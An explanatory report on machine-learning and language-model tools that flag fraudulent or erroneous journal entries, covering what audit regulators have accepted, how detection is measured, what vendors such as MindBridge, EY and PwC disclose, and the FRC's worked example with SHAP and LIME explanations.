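# AI Tools for Detecting Financial Misreporting: What Regulators Have Accepted and What Validation Evidence They Expect

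## What these tools do and what regulatory acceptance means

Audit firms, banks and regulators use software to search financial records for errors and fraud. Some of that software applies fixed rules written by people, and a growing share uses machine learning, which derives patterns from data. These tools look for misreporting, which covers misstatements (wrong amounts or disclosures in a company's financial statements, through error or fraud) and false or wrong returns that a company files with a regulator.

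Audit regulators generally permit classes of tools and inspect how auditors use them, but they do not approve products. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, and its *Thematic Review* (2025) of the six largest audit firms describes firms that certify their own tools. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. Its *Audit Focus* (2025) includes software audit tools among the good practices staff had seen at inspected firms, but names no product. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt, is publishing guides to AI tools, but its *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* describes these guides as non-authoritative and free of new requirements.

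No product-approval scheme has come to light among these bodies, though one may exist in another country. Complaints from the industry are consistent with this. In July 2026, MindBridge, which sells AI software for auditors, told the PCAOB that current oversight does not fully address how firms should document, assess and defend AI-assisted work (Tarre, 2026, *MindBridge urges clearer PCAOB guidance on AI audits*). MindBridge would have had little reason to write this if the PCAOB had already approved its product. The audit firm Grant Thornton has also asked the PCAOB for clear guidance on auditors' use of AI.

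### Why auditors test journal entries

In an external audit, independent accountants examine a company's annual financial statements. They give an opinion on whether the statements are free of material misstatement, meaning misstatement large enough to sway someone who relies on the accounts. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

A company's financial statements are drawn from its general ledger, the full set of its accounting records. The ledger is made up of journal entries, each with a date, the accounts affected, a value, a description and the name of the person who posted it. A finance director can inflate profit without forging an invoice, by posting a single year-end entry that moves a cost from expenses to assets. Controls that would stop a clerk may not stop the person in charge of them, a risk auditors call "management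 override". The US fraud standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, has a separate section on this risk. According to the PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources*, US auditors must respond with procedures that include examining journal entries and reviewing accounting estimates for bias. Auditors who follow the international standards have a similar duty to test journal entries under ISA 240, and the IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

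PCAOB staff say that fraudulent entries often involve seldom-used accounts, people who do not normally post journals, round numbers, or posting at the end of the period with little or no explanation. They also report a large number of deficiencies in auditors' testing of journal entries. Some auditors of smaller companies tested none of the journals that met their own fraud criteria, and some never checked that the list of journals was complete. A detector cannot flag a journal that the company left off that list.

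Auditors automate the search because there are too many postings to check by hand. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) write in *Machine learning for journal entry testing* that one client's ledger for one year holds thousands to hundreds of thousands of postings, of which an audit team can examine only a few in detail. A PCAOB board member, speaking personally at the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), described audit firms already running AI tools on complete populations of journals.

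### Filters, anomaly detectors, classifiers and language models

The oldest tools are rules-based filters, which flag a journal if it meets a rule. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues, 2026) used four typical ones: the 1,000 largest amounts, cash payments above €1,500, entries posted ten days or more after the document date, and entries made at weekends or outside office hours. Anyone can see why a filter flagged a given journal. But a filter catches only the pattern it was written to catch, and it also flags every innocent journal that fits that pattern. Those four filters flagged about a fifth of the 51,076 journals in a simulated ledger.

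Anomaly detection ranks records by how unusual they are compared with the rest of the data. An isolation forest, one common method, repeatedly splits the data at random until each record is alone; the fewer splits it takes to isolate a record, the more unusual the record is. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error marks a record that does not fit the general pattern. *Detection of Anomalies in Large Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes global anomalies, where a single value is rare, from local anomalies, where each value is common but the combination is rare. Filters are designed mostly for global anomalies. Most would pass a payment of ordinary size to an ordinary account by a clerk who never otherwise uses that account,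 but an anomaly detector might catch it.

Some unusual entries are legitimate, and fraudulent ones can look routine. If a company books false entries to the same odd account every week, they become part of its normal pattern. The FRC raises this weakness in its worked example of a journal-testing tool.

In principle, a supervised classifier can detect even common kinds of fraud, because it learns from past records labelled fraudulent or legitimate. But genuine misstatements are rare and almost never labelled, as Gronewald and colleagues note, and *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (2025) calls label-free methods essential for accounting journals.

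The newest tools are large language models, which generate text from patterns in very large bodies of text. In *AuditCopilot*, Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) gave such models each journal entry as a short structured record, together with summary statistics for the whole ledger and the output of an isolation forest. The model returned a yes-or-no label and an explanation in plain English. The results depended a good deal on the isolation forest. When the researchers withheld its output, false alarms from one model, Gemma-7B, rose from 32 to 1,973 in a set of about 5,000 records. Most of the models tested were small, and stronger ones have appeared since.

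### Who regulates what

Standard setters write the rules for audits. The IAASB does this internationally, but it carries out no inspections, and its standards bind auditors only in countries that have adopted them. Audit regulators inspect audit firms and can penalise them, and the FRC and the PCAOB also set standards for their own countries. Securities regulators oversee companies that sell shares or bonds to the public and the reports those companies publish. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also oversees the PCAOB, whose 2024 amendments to its standard on audit evidence needed the SEC's approval. Such approval applies only to the rule and does not endorse any software.

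Bank supervisors expect a bank to test, approve and monitor the models it relies on, a discipline called model risk management, which can cover models that look for misreporting. Professional bodies add non-binding advice. The American Institute of CPAs, which represents US accountants, issued a practice aid on AI in October 2026. Bacudo (2026) reported in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* that one half covers a company's use of AI in its own financial reporting and the other covers the auditor's tools. The same anomaly detector falls under different rules depending on whether the company or its auditor runs it on the company's ledger.

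### Four senses of "accepted"

A claim that regulators have accepted a tool can mean four quite different things.

Regulatory acceptance can mean that a regulator has examined a particular tool and formally approved it. Audit regulators do not appear to do this. The closest equivalent in the United States is a consultation process that the PCAOB (2026) announced in June, which lets audit firms ask its staff questions. A firm could presumably describe its software in a question, but the staff would respond with an informal view on how to apply a standard.

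More often, a claim of regulatory acceptance means that the rules allow a class of tools and the user must show that a given tool is fit for use. Under the UK's quality management standard, ISQM (UK) 1, audit firms must obtain or develop appropriate technology, maintain it and use it properly. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) offers guidance on documenting AI tools, describes it as "not prescriptive", and confirms that the FRC will assess firms only against the auditing and quality management standards. Firms use a process called certification to check that a tool is reliable and suitable, both before auditors start using it and while it remains in use. The firm decides whether to certify a tool and is responsible if that decision turns out badly. "You can't blame it on the box," the FRC's Mark Babington said, as Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures* reported.

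A third possibility is inspected use, where a regulator has inspected audits in which the tool was used. The FRC reports that its inspectors see a growing number and variety of automated tools and techniques, its term for technology that auditors use to assess risk or obtain evidence. Inspected use provides limited support for a tool because inspectors judge whether the audit team obtained enough evidence for its opinion. An audit can pass inspection without anyone having measured how many frauds the tool misses. None of the six firms formally monitored how its tools affected audit quality. The PCAOB board member who praised AI testing of whole ledgers also called for inspectors to receive training and clear criteria for judging it, which suggests that they lacked them in late 2025.

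Finally, a regulator may use a model itself, for example to choose which company filings its staff should read first. This use is less demanding than an auditor's, because a false alarm wastes some staff time and no audit opinion depends on the result. The regulator's use of a model shows that it finds the model useful for directing attention, but does not give anyone else permission to rely on it.

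### How to measure a detector

Even when regulators permit a tool, its user must still show that it works for its intended purpose. The testing and review meant to show this are called validation. One form of validation is a backtest, which tests a model on past cases that have known outcomes and were not used to build it. Researchers backtest company-level fraud models on past enforcement cases.

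The two most important measures are recall, the share of wrong records that the tool flags, and precision, the share of flagged records that are wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate records that the tool flags. A tool can have a very low false-positive rate and very low precision at the same time, even though the two measures sound like opposites.

Suppose a ledger holds 100,000 journal entries, of which 20 are fraudulent, and a tool has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

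| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | about 1,000 | about 1,018 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 98,980 | about 98,982 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The tool finds 18 of the 20 frauds. It also flags 1% of the 99,980 legitimate journals, or about 1,000. Precision, the share of flagged journals that are fraudulent, is therefore 18 divided by 1,018, or about 1.8%. At fifteen minutes per journal, an auditor would need about 250 hours to review them all.

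Precision is low because the base rate, the share of journals that are fraudulent, is only 0.0002, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags. For base rate p, recall r and false-positive rate f, precision equals rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 2%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 15%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all journals that the tool classifies correctly, is misleading here because the tool in the example scores 99.0%, while a tool that flagged nothing would score 99.98%. The example tool is still far better than random selection. Its list of 1,018 journals contains 18 frauds, and a random selection of the same size would contain 0.2 on average. Whether that is good enough depends on what the auditor does next and whether the firm has budgeted for that work.

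Published figures need the same care. In one test by Kadir and colleagues, the rules-based filters have a reported precision of 0.53, but the accompanying counts show only 50 real anomalies among 992 flags, or 5%. The higher figure matches an average of the precision for flagged records and the precision for unflagged records. The latter is nearly perfect for almost any tool when anomalies are rare. An audit firm that read 0.53 as the share of flags that are correct would expect about ten times as many real anomalies as its staff would find.

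Explainability is how far a user can understand why a tool produced a particular output. The FRC distinguishes this from knowing the model's inner workings, and accepts approximate explanations that relate inputs to outputs. A fluent explanation can still be wrong. Kadir and colleagues caution that the explanations their language models generated may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

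Human review is a competent person's check of an output before anyone relies on it. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) uses the broader term "human in the loop" for a person who directs, authorises or reviews what a system does while it runs. A well-known risk is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. With a journal detector, this bias probably does the most harm among the 98,982 journals it did not flag, because an auditor may assume they are sound and never examine them.

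### Unknown frauds and planted errors

On a live audit, unlike in the invented example, nobody knows the number of frauds. Auditors can estimate precision by following up the flagged journals and counting the fraudulent ones, though they will miss any fraud that the follow-up fails to detect. Recall is much harder to estimate because it requires the number of frauds in the journals that nobody examined. If the team finds 18 frauds, recall is 90% if 2 others remain hidden and about 8% if 200 do, but the audit file would look the same in both cases.

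The team could test a random sample of the unflagged journals, but frauds are too rare for the team to learn much from a sample of practical size. If it examined 1,000 of the 98,982 and found no frauds, the fraud rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. That would mean roughly 300 hidden frauds.

Researchers and audit firms therefore plant errors in a real or simulated ledger by altering some journal entries, then count how many the tool finds. This shows whether the software runs properly, how well it detects the kinds of error planted, and how two tools compare on the same data. It does not directly measure recall for real fraud, because the tester decides what the errors look like.

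Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues tested rules-based filters on a simulated ledger with 573 planted anomalies. The filters caught every one but also raised 10,019 false alarms. As the researchers point out, perfect recall was certain in advance because they had planted anomalies only among journals that the filters select. Their more interesting result came from feeding the filter results into an isolation forest, which again found all 573 and cut the false alarms to 1,881. Its precision was about 23% in a ledger where one journal in 89 was anomalous. At the invented example's base rate of one in 5,000, the same false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.5%.

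Real ledgers are a more realistic setting for planted errors, but they can also contain genuine anomalies that no one has labelled. Gronewald and colleagues planted five types of anomaly in four real client ledgers. Any genuine anomaly that a tool found there counted as a false alarm because it had no label. Measured precision is therefore a lower bound, and measured recall covers only the planted anomalies.

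On the study's largest ledger, which had 279,975 postings, three of the nine detectors each produced a list in which about 98 of the first 100 postings were planted anomalies. On average, at least 95.8 of those were of a single type, postings to an account that appeared nowhere else in the ledger. The data encoding gave each such account its own column, which made it very easy to spot. Another detector found only a third as many anomalies, but they covered several types, and an auditor worried about more than one kind of fraud might well prefer it. The planted errors were also fairly conspicuous. Even at the hardest setting, an extreme amount was as far from the norm as the ledger's 99.9th percentile, whereas a person falsifying accounts has good reason to choose an ordinary figure.

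Some tests use the output of older tools as labels instead of planting errors. Kadir and colleagues had a real ledger with no record of fraud, so they treated the journals flagged by rules-based filters as the true anomalies. Their best-balanced model reached a precision of 89% and a recall of 78%. These figures measure agreement with the filters, so a real fraud that the model found and the filters missed would have counted as a false positive.

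Feeding auditors' findings back into a tool does not obviously solve the problem either. Gronewald and colleagues tested a detector on a simulated ledger with eight types of anomaly, giving it the correct label of each entry as a reviewer reached it. The average number of anomalies in 100 reviews rose from 40.0 to 68.3, but the average number of types rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. The labels came from entries the detector had already ranked highly, and it mostly learned to find more anomalies of the same types.

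## Named audit tools and what regulators have said about them

Gronewald, Kadir and their colleagues reported how many anomalies their detectors found and how many false alarms they raised. The companies behind the best-known commercial tools publish far less. Most only describe the product, though MindBridge has also commissioned outside reviews of its algorithms. No regulator is known to have reported how many misstatements a named audit tool catches.

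Vendors' claims, independent assurance reports and regulators' findings carry different weight when cited as proof that a tool works. A vendor's claim explains how a product is meant to work and comes from a company that profits if buyers believe it. An assurance report is an outside reviewer's opinion on a particular question, often one the vendor chose, so a reader needs to know the question and see the answer. A regulator has no product to sell and can demand a firm's working papers, but its findings are normally about audits and audit firms rather than software.

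### How MindBridge scores transactions

MindBridge, founded in Ottawa in 2015, sells a platform that gives each transaction a risk score. The trade publication Central Banking's *Best machine learning solution for regulatory compliance* says the platform combines business rules, statistical models and machine learning. One component is outlier detection. In *Building trust in artificial intelligence for audit*, MindBridge concedes that outlier detection has no deep knowledge of accounting practice. The company therefore adds an "Expert Score", which draws on human experts' understanding of business processes and of how money normally flows between accounts. Presumably a rare entry then gets a lower risk score if it makes commercial sense.

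The announcement of MindBridge's partnership with the audit firm BDO UK describes MindBridge as analysing 100% of transactions. That is a claim about coverage, which is easy to mistake for recall. The tool in the earlier invented example also scored every journal in the ledger but missed 2 of the 20 frauds.

An evaluator tested the latest version of MindBridge's Ai Auditor under a software evaluation scheme run by the ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. The evaluation opens with matters to consider before purchase and describes the product as a way for auditors to gain reasonable assurance. It is advice to prospective buyers, not a regulator's approval, although the ICAEW also registers and monitors audit firms. An auditor who relied on the evaluation would still have to show that the tool suited the audit in question.

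### The independent reviews of MindBridge's algorithms

In September 2021 MindBridge (2021) announced that University College London's consultancy arm, UCL Consultants, had audited its algorithms. The reviewers were Adriano Soares Koshiyama and Emre Kazim, both specialists in auditing AI systems. They had "glass-box" access, the most open of seven levels, which let them examine the algorithms in full. They rated the algorithms green in all four categories: privacy, explainability, robustness and bias.

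According to MindBridge's summary, UCL Consultants set out to check whether the algorithms worked as designed, what they did while running, and whether MindBridge had adequate processes for testing them and introducing new ones. The reviewers fed in different data and settings and recorded the results. They interviewed the chief technology officer and other key staff, and assessed the team's expertise. They also compared the platform's output with that of separate validation code.

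That last test is a good way to find programming errors. If two implementations of the same method give the same scores on the same data, the product's code probably does what its designers intended. But if the method itself gives a low score to a certain kind of fraud, both implementations will do the same, and the product will still pass the test.

The review may have gone further than this. MindBridge says the robustness criteria covered the ability to "score risk properly", which could include tests on known errors. But the public summary gives no recall or precision figures and doesn't describe the test data. MindBridge supplies the full report on request to customers, regulators and others who must rely on the algorithms, so an audit firm considering the product could ask for it and check for those figures. Everyone else has only MindBridge's own summary, which is closer to a vendor's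 claim than to the independent report.

MindBridge later commissioned another review from Holistic AI, a company that audits AI systems. A Holistic AI case study describes an assessment of more than 60 algorithms for correctness, resilience and documentation quality, again with glass-box access. The reviewers produced a spreadsheet and a test file for each algorithm. MindBridge's *Beyond the Black Box* lists the questions the review explored, such as whether results are reproducible under different data conditions, but gives no results.

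The two reviews are less independent of each other than they look, so the second adds less than a review by different people would. Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, and Leavy, in *The Rise of Algorithmic Auditing*, identifies Koshiyama as its chief executive. MindBridge commissioned the work, but that does not discredit it, since companies also choose and pay their financial auditors.

Neither review's published list of categories includes efficacy, the category that would cover frauds a detector misses. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, in its entry on Holistic AI's own governance platform, defines efficacy as the risk of a system "underperforming relative to its use case" and lists it separately from robustness, privacy and explainability.

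There is also no settled standard yet for what such a review must contain. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising a UK government paper, notes that the national accreditation body does not accredit existing certifications for AI assurance. MindBridge nevertheless told auditors in 2021 that the review would let them "sample fewer items and spend more time where it matters most". An auditor who tests fewer low-scored items is relying on the tool to have missed few misstatements among them, and the published material gives no basis for estimating how many it misses.

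### Why a SOC 2 report does not show detection

Vendors of accounting software often advertise a SOC 2 report. In this report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type II report, the accountant tests whether those controls worked over a period. Audit firms have good reason to ask for one, because they may upload a client's entire ledger to somebody else's servers.

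A SOC 2 report does not measure detection. A tool that encrypts its data, restricts access, logs every change and gives every journal the lowest possible risk score could have a clean SOC 2 report and a recall of zero. Processing integrity comes closest to covering detection, but it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately according to its specification, and a vendor can write a specification with no recall target.

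Washinmura's *First Accounting Obtains SOC 2 Type II Assurance Report* (2026) describes a Tokyo company's report as validating the security and internal controls of its accounting AI services. HighRadius' *Anomaly Management*, a page for a product that flags unusual accounting entries, cites SOC 2 in answer to a question about data security and privacy. Neither source presents the SOC 2 report as evidence that the company's software finds errors, and a buyer should not treat it as such.

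### The Bank of England's trials

The Bank of England itself tested MindBridge's software on regulatory returns from financial institutions, not on an audit. The Bank's Data and Statistics Division checks these returns for implausible figures. An error in a return does not necessarily affect audited accounts.

For its first trial, described in the Bank of England's *FinTech Accelerator Proof of Concept*, the Bank gave MindBridge about 100,000 data points from credit unions (member-owned lenders). The data covered seven years, with sensitive details removed. Over eight weeks, MindBridge adapted Ai Auditor into a custom tool that scored each data point. Staff could track a suspicious figure over time and compare it with figures from similar institutions to see whether a change had affected one credit union or the whole sector. They could also mark items as suspicious or safe, and the tool would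 adjust its scores.

The Bank concluded that the tool "can usefully detect anomalies in datasets" and that its interface was intuitive. It did not publish how many errors the data contained, how many the tool found or how many false alarms it raised. The learning feature was only demonstrated, using a scenario that MindBridge supplied. The Bank noted that staff would have to run the tool repeatedly in their ordinary work to test this feature fully.

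The Bank of England's *FinTech Proof of Concept* describes a second trial, in which the Bank ran two versions of the tool inside its own secure systems. One version examined operational returns from credit unions, and the other examined the daily trades used to calculate SONIA, an interest-rate benchmark that the Bank administers. The most useful techniques identified trades that were unusual for a particular counterparty. The flags were most useful for retrospective checks, and the learning feature showed "promising signs" of being useful over longer periods. The Bank again published no detection rates, and it thought that further tuning was possible but beyond the trial's scope.

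The Bank originally described the first trial's data as historical data with sensitive details removed, but in its account of the second trial it called the same data "synthesized". If some of the figures were artificial, the first trial is weaker evidence than it appears.

The Bank of England's two engagements with MindBridge ended with the trials, according to its *MindBridge Analytics Inc proof of concept* (2017) and its follow-up of the same title (2018). The Bank found the software promising for checking its own data but did not judge whether auditors could rely on it. Others have nonetheless treated the trials as a kind of endorsement. In explaining an award to MindBridge, Central Banking cited the Bank's trial as one of the client examples that made the technology's promise "evident". Central Banking's *Bank of Canada picks MindBridge for AI fraud detection trial* reported that Canada's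 central bank also chose MindBridge for a short trial on payments fraud, but no published result has been found.

### EY's general-ledger anomaly detector

Naoto Ichihara, an audit partner at EY's Japanese firm, wrote the first version of the EY Helix GL Anomaly Detector, or Helix GLAD. It uses machine learning to pick out unusual journal entries, which auditors then evaluate. EY's *How an AI application can help auditors detect fraud* does not explain how the tool calculates its scores. EY has patented the technology, so a technical description presumably exists.

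Ichihara's team expected auditors to distrust an unproven tool, so it ran a test on data in which it had already determined which entries were fraudulent. EY reports that the audit team watched the algorithm "correctly uncover" them. EY doesn't say how many frauds there were, how many false alarms the algorithm raised, or how Ichihara's team chose the fraudulent entries. If Ichihara's team planted them, the result has the usual weakness of planted errors.

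The missing false-alarm figure matters because of the scale EY describes. It gives the example of a database of 100 million entries, of which perhaps 10 are cause for concern. Even a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce about 100 false alarms in that database.

Auditors also could not tell why the early tool had flagged an entry, so EY's developers added visual maps showing the flagged entries and the reasons they were flagged. EY tried the tool on about 20 audits in its 2018 financial year and expected to use it on 100 the following year. It also expected detection to improve as auditors responded to the flags, though such feedback did little to widen the range of anomalies that Gronewald and colleagues' detector found.

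*AI* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports that the share of EY's inspected US audits with serious deficiencies fell from 28% to 5% in a year, according to PCAOB figures. EY, not the PCAOB, called this the "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI. The investment also covered training and changes in how teams divided their work, so even if it caused the improvement, how much AI contributed is unknown.

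### PwC's GL.ai and its 2026 limits on AI

PwC has disclosed more than EY about what its detector checks. PwC's *GL.ai* (2018) describes a tool that compares each journal entry with what is normal for the company and for the person who posted it. The tool uses the accounts involved, the amount, the date and time of posting, the user, and whether the entry was posted unusually late in closing the books.

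In one example from the brochure, a journal pairs cost of sales with revenue, a combination the company used only once in the year. Another combination appeared 699 times, but the value posted to it in the twelfth period was far higher than in other periods. GL.ai would flag both. It also records every unusual feature of a journal, so an entry posted at an unusual hour for the user and to an unusual combination of accounts for the company stands out more than an entry with only one of those features.

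This makes GL.ai's flags fairly easy to explain to an auditor, at least as PwC presents them. PwC does not explain how the tool weights the features. It promises that GL.ai will identify unusual transactions "with precision and speed", but gives no figures for statistical precision or recall.

PwC's more recent public statements concern its controls over AI in general. *Experience beyond numbers* says that the US firm pilots and validates new capabilities before deployment and runs them in secure environments governed by its quality and independence standards. It also says that the firm's professionals direct, supervise and review every use of AI and make every judgement, conclusion and sign-off. Byrne and Griggs (2026), in *Our focus on audit quality*, likewise say that audit decisions and conclusions "remain human-led" when generative AI is used. Byrne leads PwC's US assurance practice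 and Griggs is its senior partner, so this is the firm's official position. A trade press article, *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight* (Cohn, 2026), compares these controls with the firm's rapid expansion of AI.

PwC planned to have AI tools at every stage of an audit by 2026, from planning to the review of financial statements, according to Scottish Financial News' *PwC expects end-to-end AI audit automation within the year*. The commitment to human sign-off establishes who is responsible for the opinion, but not how accurate a tool must be to pass validation. PwC has not said in these statements what it measures or what counts as a pass.

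The PCAOB (2026) published its latest inspection report on PwC in June. The report's most serious category covers audits in which PwC issued its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. Byrne and Griggs report that 6 of 64 inspected audits, or 9%, fell into this category, down from 16% a year earlier. Even if the PCAOB had picked those 64 audits at random, the margin of error would run from about 4% to 19%, so chance could explain much of the fall. EY's rate also fell in the same inspection cycle, and anything that affected both firms, including the PCAOB's choice of audits, could have contributed.

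### KPMG, Deloitte and the Japanese regulator's reports

KPMG's audit platform is Clara and Deloitte's is Omnia. No detection rates have been found for the machine-learning tools in either, although one of the firms' many national practices, which publish separately, may have released some. Deloitte's contribution to the Center for Audit Quality's *Enhancing investor confidence in an era of AI-driven innovation* is a statement of principle, saying that analytics can let teams assess more of the data and concentrate on higher-risk areas while auditors remain responsible for the conclusions. Bloomberg Tax's *Japanese Auditors' AI Use Spurs Call for Guidelines, Consistency* (2024) reported that Deloitte and EY were starting to use AI in Japan to compare companies' current financial data with past data.

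Japan's audit regulator, the Certified Public Accountants and Auditing Oversight Board (CPAAOB), surveys the technology that audit firms use. Its annual monitoring report, *令和８年版モニタリングレポート* (2026), lists tools by category and does not name any products. The report covers the Japanese firms of Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC as one group. This group has installed journal-analysis tools that detect abnormal entries and AI that uses past financial information to predict fraud. The CPAAOB's *Operation of Audit Firms* (2025) had listed the fraud-prediction AI as still being introduced. Some of these tools learn from companies' annual securities reports and past cases of improper accounting, then show the audit team suspicious accounts and journals.

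The CPAAOB also comments on how well the tools perform, which is rare for an audit regulator. It writes, without giving figures, that fraud-detection tools have become more accurate and that firms are still developing tools to catch riskier transactions and more complex schemes. In 2025 it noted that firms were using backtests to improve their AI tools but had too little data on fraudulent accounting. It did not publish any backtest results. Its list of installed tools comes mainly from information the firms supplied, so it is good evidence that firms use the tools but not that the tools work. In its inspections, the CPAAOB has also seen audit teams at large firms use data-analysis tools to respond to fraud risk.

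Regulators have been more willing to criticise how firms talk about these tools. Hodge (2026) reports in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* that in November 2026 the FRC warned audit firms not to overhype AI to sell clients additional services. An auditor who wants to sell a client more services has a reason to avoid upsetting them, and independence rules exist partly to limit that pressure.

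### Where each tool stands

Auditors use these products with permission, but none appears to have a regulator's formal approval. The only documented inspections of auditors' use of such tools are from Japan, and they don't name the tools. The tools may include Helix GLAD or GL.ai, but the CPAAOB's categories are too broad to confirm this. An inspection report in another country could name a product.

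| Tool | Sense of acceptance | Public evidence of detection | Regulators' published findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindBridge, as used by auditors | Permission | Summaries of two reviews; no detection rates | None found |
| MindBridge, as adapted for the Bank of England | Regulator's own use, in trials that have ended | The Bank's judgement that it was useful; no detection rates | Two short trial reports |
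| EY Helix GL Anomaly Detector | Permission | EY's description of one test; no detection rates | None found |
| PwC GL.ai | Permission | Worked examples; no detection rates | None found |
| Machine-learning tools in KPMG Clara and Deloitte Omnia | Permission | None found | None found |
| Unnamed tools at the Japanese firms of Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC | Inspected use, as a category | The CPAAOB's comment that accuracy has improved; no figures | In use; no product named |

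## The UK regulator's worked example of a journal-testing tool

The public material on named products gives audit firms little help with choosing, testing and using one. The FRC's guidance *AI in audit*, dated 26 June 2025, covers those steps in detail through a fictional example. In it, an audit firm, XYZ LLP, builds a journal-testing tool and runs it on the ledger of a listed retailer, ABC PLC. The second part of the guidance lists what firms should document about the AI tools they use on audits.

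The FRC (2025) developed the guidance with its Technology Working Group, which draws on technical experts from across the audit profession. Grant Thornton was among the contributors, according to ICAEW's *FRC publishes landmark guidance on the uses of AI for audit* (2025). So the example probably reflects both what the regulator wanted and what audit firms thought they could manage. The FRC still lists the 2025 guidance beside its March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI.

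### Choosing and testing the model

XYZ wants to catch subtler patterns than its rules-based filters can, and it narrows the choice to two kinds of model. The first, which the FRC calls an unsupervised machine learning model, applies statistical techniques to each client's ledger to find entries that are unusual for that ledger, as an isolation forest does. The second is a neural network that learns patterns from the client's current and past data, then looks for transactions that deviate from them. An autoencoder would fit this description. The FRC considers either suitable and does not say which one XYZ chose.

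These labels may confuse readers who know the research. Specialists call a model unsupervised if it learns without being told which records are wrong, and *RESHAPE* (Müller, Schreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for autoencoders too. A separate training stage sets XYZ's neural network apart and raises the questions of what data the network learns from and when it stops learning.

XYZ reuses the network's underlying design from one audit to the next but trains the network from scratch on each client's data alone. That should help to keep clients' data confidential, though it means the tool cannot apply patterns from a fraud at one retailer to the audit of another. Training on past years also has a drawback, since the network may learn to treat a long-running fraud as normal.

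XYZ tests either model on a mixture of real and synthetic data. It obtains authorisation from the companies whose data it uses and makes sure that it processes the data lawfully.

If XYZ chooses the neural network, it also tests for bias. The FRC does not define bias here or describe the test. In a ledger, a biased model might give high scores to everything posted by a small subsidiary or the only bookkeeper on the night shift, because few other entries look like theirs. The FRC mentions this test only for the neural network, but the other model also scores entries by rarity and could easily have the same fault.

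XYZ also freezes the network before auditors use it, so it does not learn during live audits. A network that kept learning could score the same journal differently on different days, and a reviewer might be unable to reproduce the list of flagged journals. The FRC does not explain how XYZ can both freeze the network and train it on each client. Presumably XYZ trains the network on ABC's data and then freezes it before the audit team runs it.

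Freezing a network preserves the result of one training run, but another run on the same data might have produced a noticeably different network. Gronewald and colleagues trained one type of autoencoder three times on the same synthetic ledger, changing only the random starting point. The first 100 entries on the three resulting lists contained 19, 37 and 64 anomalies. XYZ's central tests therefore show how well its design performed on the test ledgers, but the network trained on ABC's data could do much better or worse. The FRC's example does not mention any test of that network.

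### How SHAP and LIME explain a flag

XYZ decides that its auditors must be able to see which features made a journal look unusual, so that they can choose suitable follow-up work. For example, they might check the invoice if the amount is unusual, or go to the person who authorised the entry if the user is unusual. Neural networks do not provide these reasons by themselves, but the FRC names Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) and Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) as techniques that can.

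SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. The features of the journal are the players, and the model's score is the winnings. Let v(S) be the average score when the model knows only the features in a set S and the other features take values from a background sample. The contribution of feature i is then

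φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features, |S| is the number in the set, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. In other words, SHAP adds the feature to every possible combination of the others and takes a weighted average of the changes in score.

In an invented example, a journal has two features, its posting time and its account. The average journal scores 0.10. Knowing only this journal's time raises the score to 0.20, knowing only its account raises it to 0.30, and knowing both raises it to 0.80. The time adds 0.10 if it is included first and 0.50 if it is included second, and SHAP averages the two to get a contribution of 0.30. The account adds 0.20 or 0.60, so its contribution is 0.40. The two contributions add up to 0.70, the full rise from the average score.

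SHAP can obscure the effect of a combination of features. In this example, most of the score comes from the combination of that time with that account, which separately would add only 0.10 and 0.20. SHAP divides the combination's effect between the two features, so an auditor who sees 0.30 and 0.40 cannot tell that the pairing is the odd part. SHAP also misses relationships between separate transactions. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) makes this criticism in the context of money laundering, where a large transfer may be suspicious only because of its place in a chain of transfers.

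The number of combinations doubles with each added feature. XYZ's tool needs at least six data fields, which give 64 combinations, but models usually turn each field into several columns of numbers. In one study, Gronewald and colleagues represented each journal by 92 numbers, which would give about 5 × 10²⁷ combinations. Practical versions of SHAP therefore estimate the contributions from a sample.

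LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one journal. It makes many slightly altered copies of the journal, records the model's score for each, and fits a linear regression that gives the closest copies the most weight. If small changes in the amount change the score a lot, the amount gets a large coefficient. The formula may be badly wrong for journals that are quite different from the original.

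*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) reported that SHAP gave more robust explanations than LIME in tests on autoencoders. But neither technique was designed for a model with many outputs, such as an autoencoder that reconstructs every column of a journal. Explaining the whole reconstruction error may not show an auditor which field looks wrong, and explaining every column separately gives the auditor too much to read.

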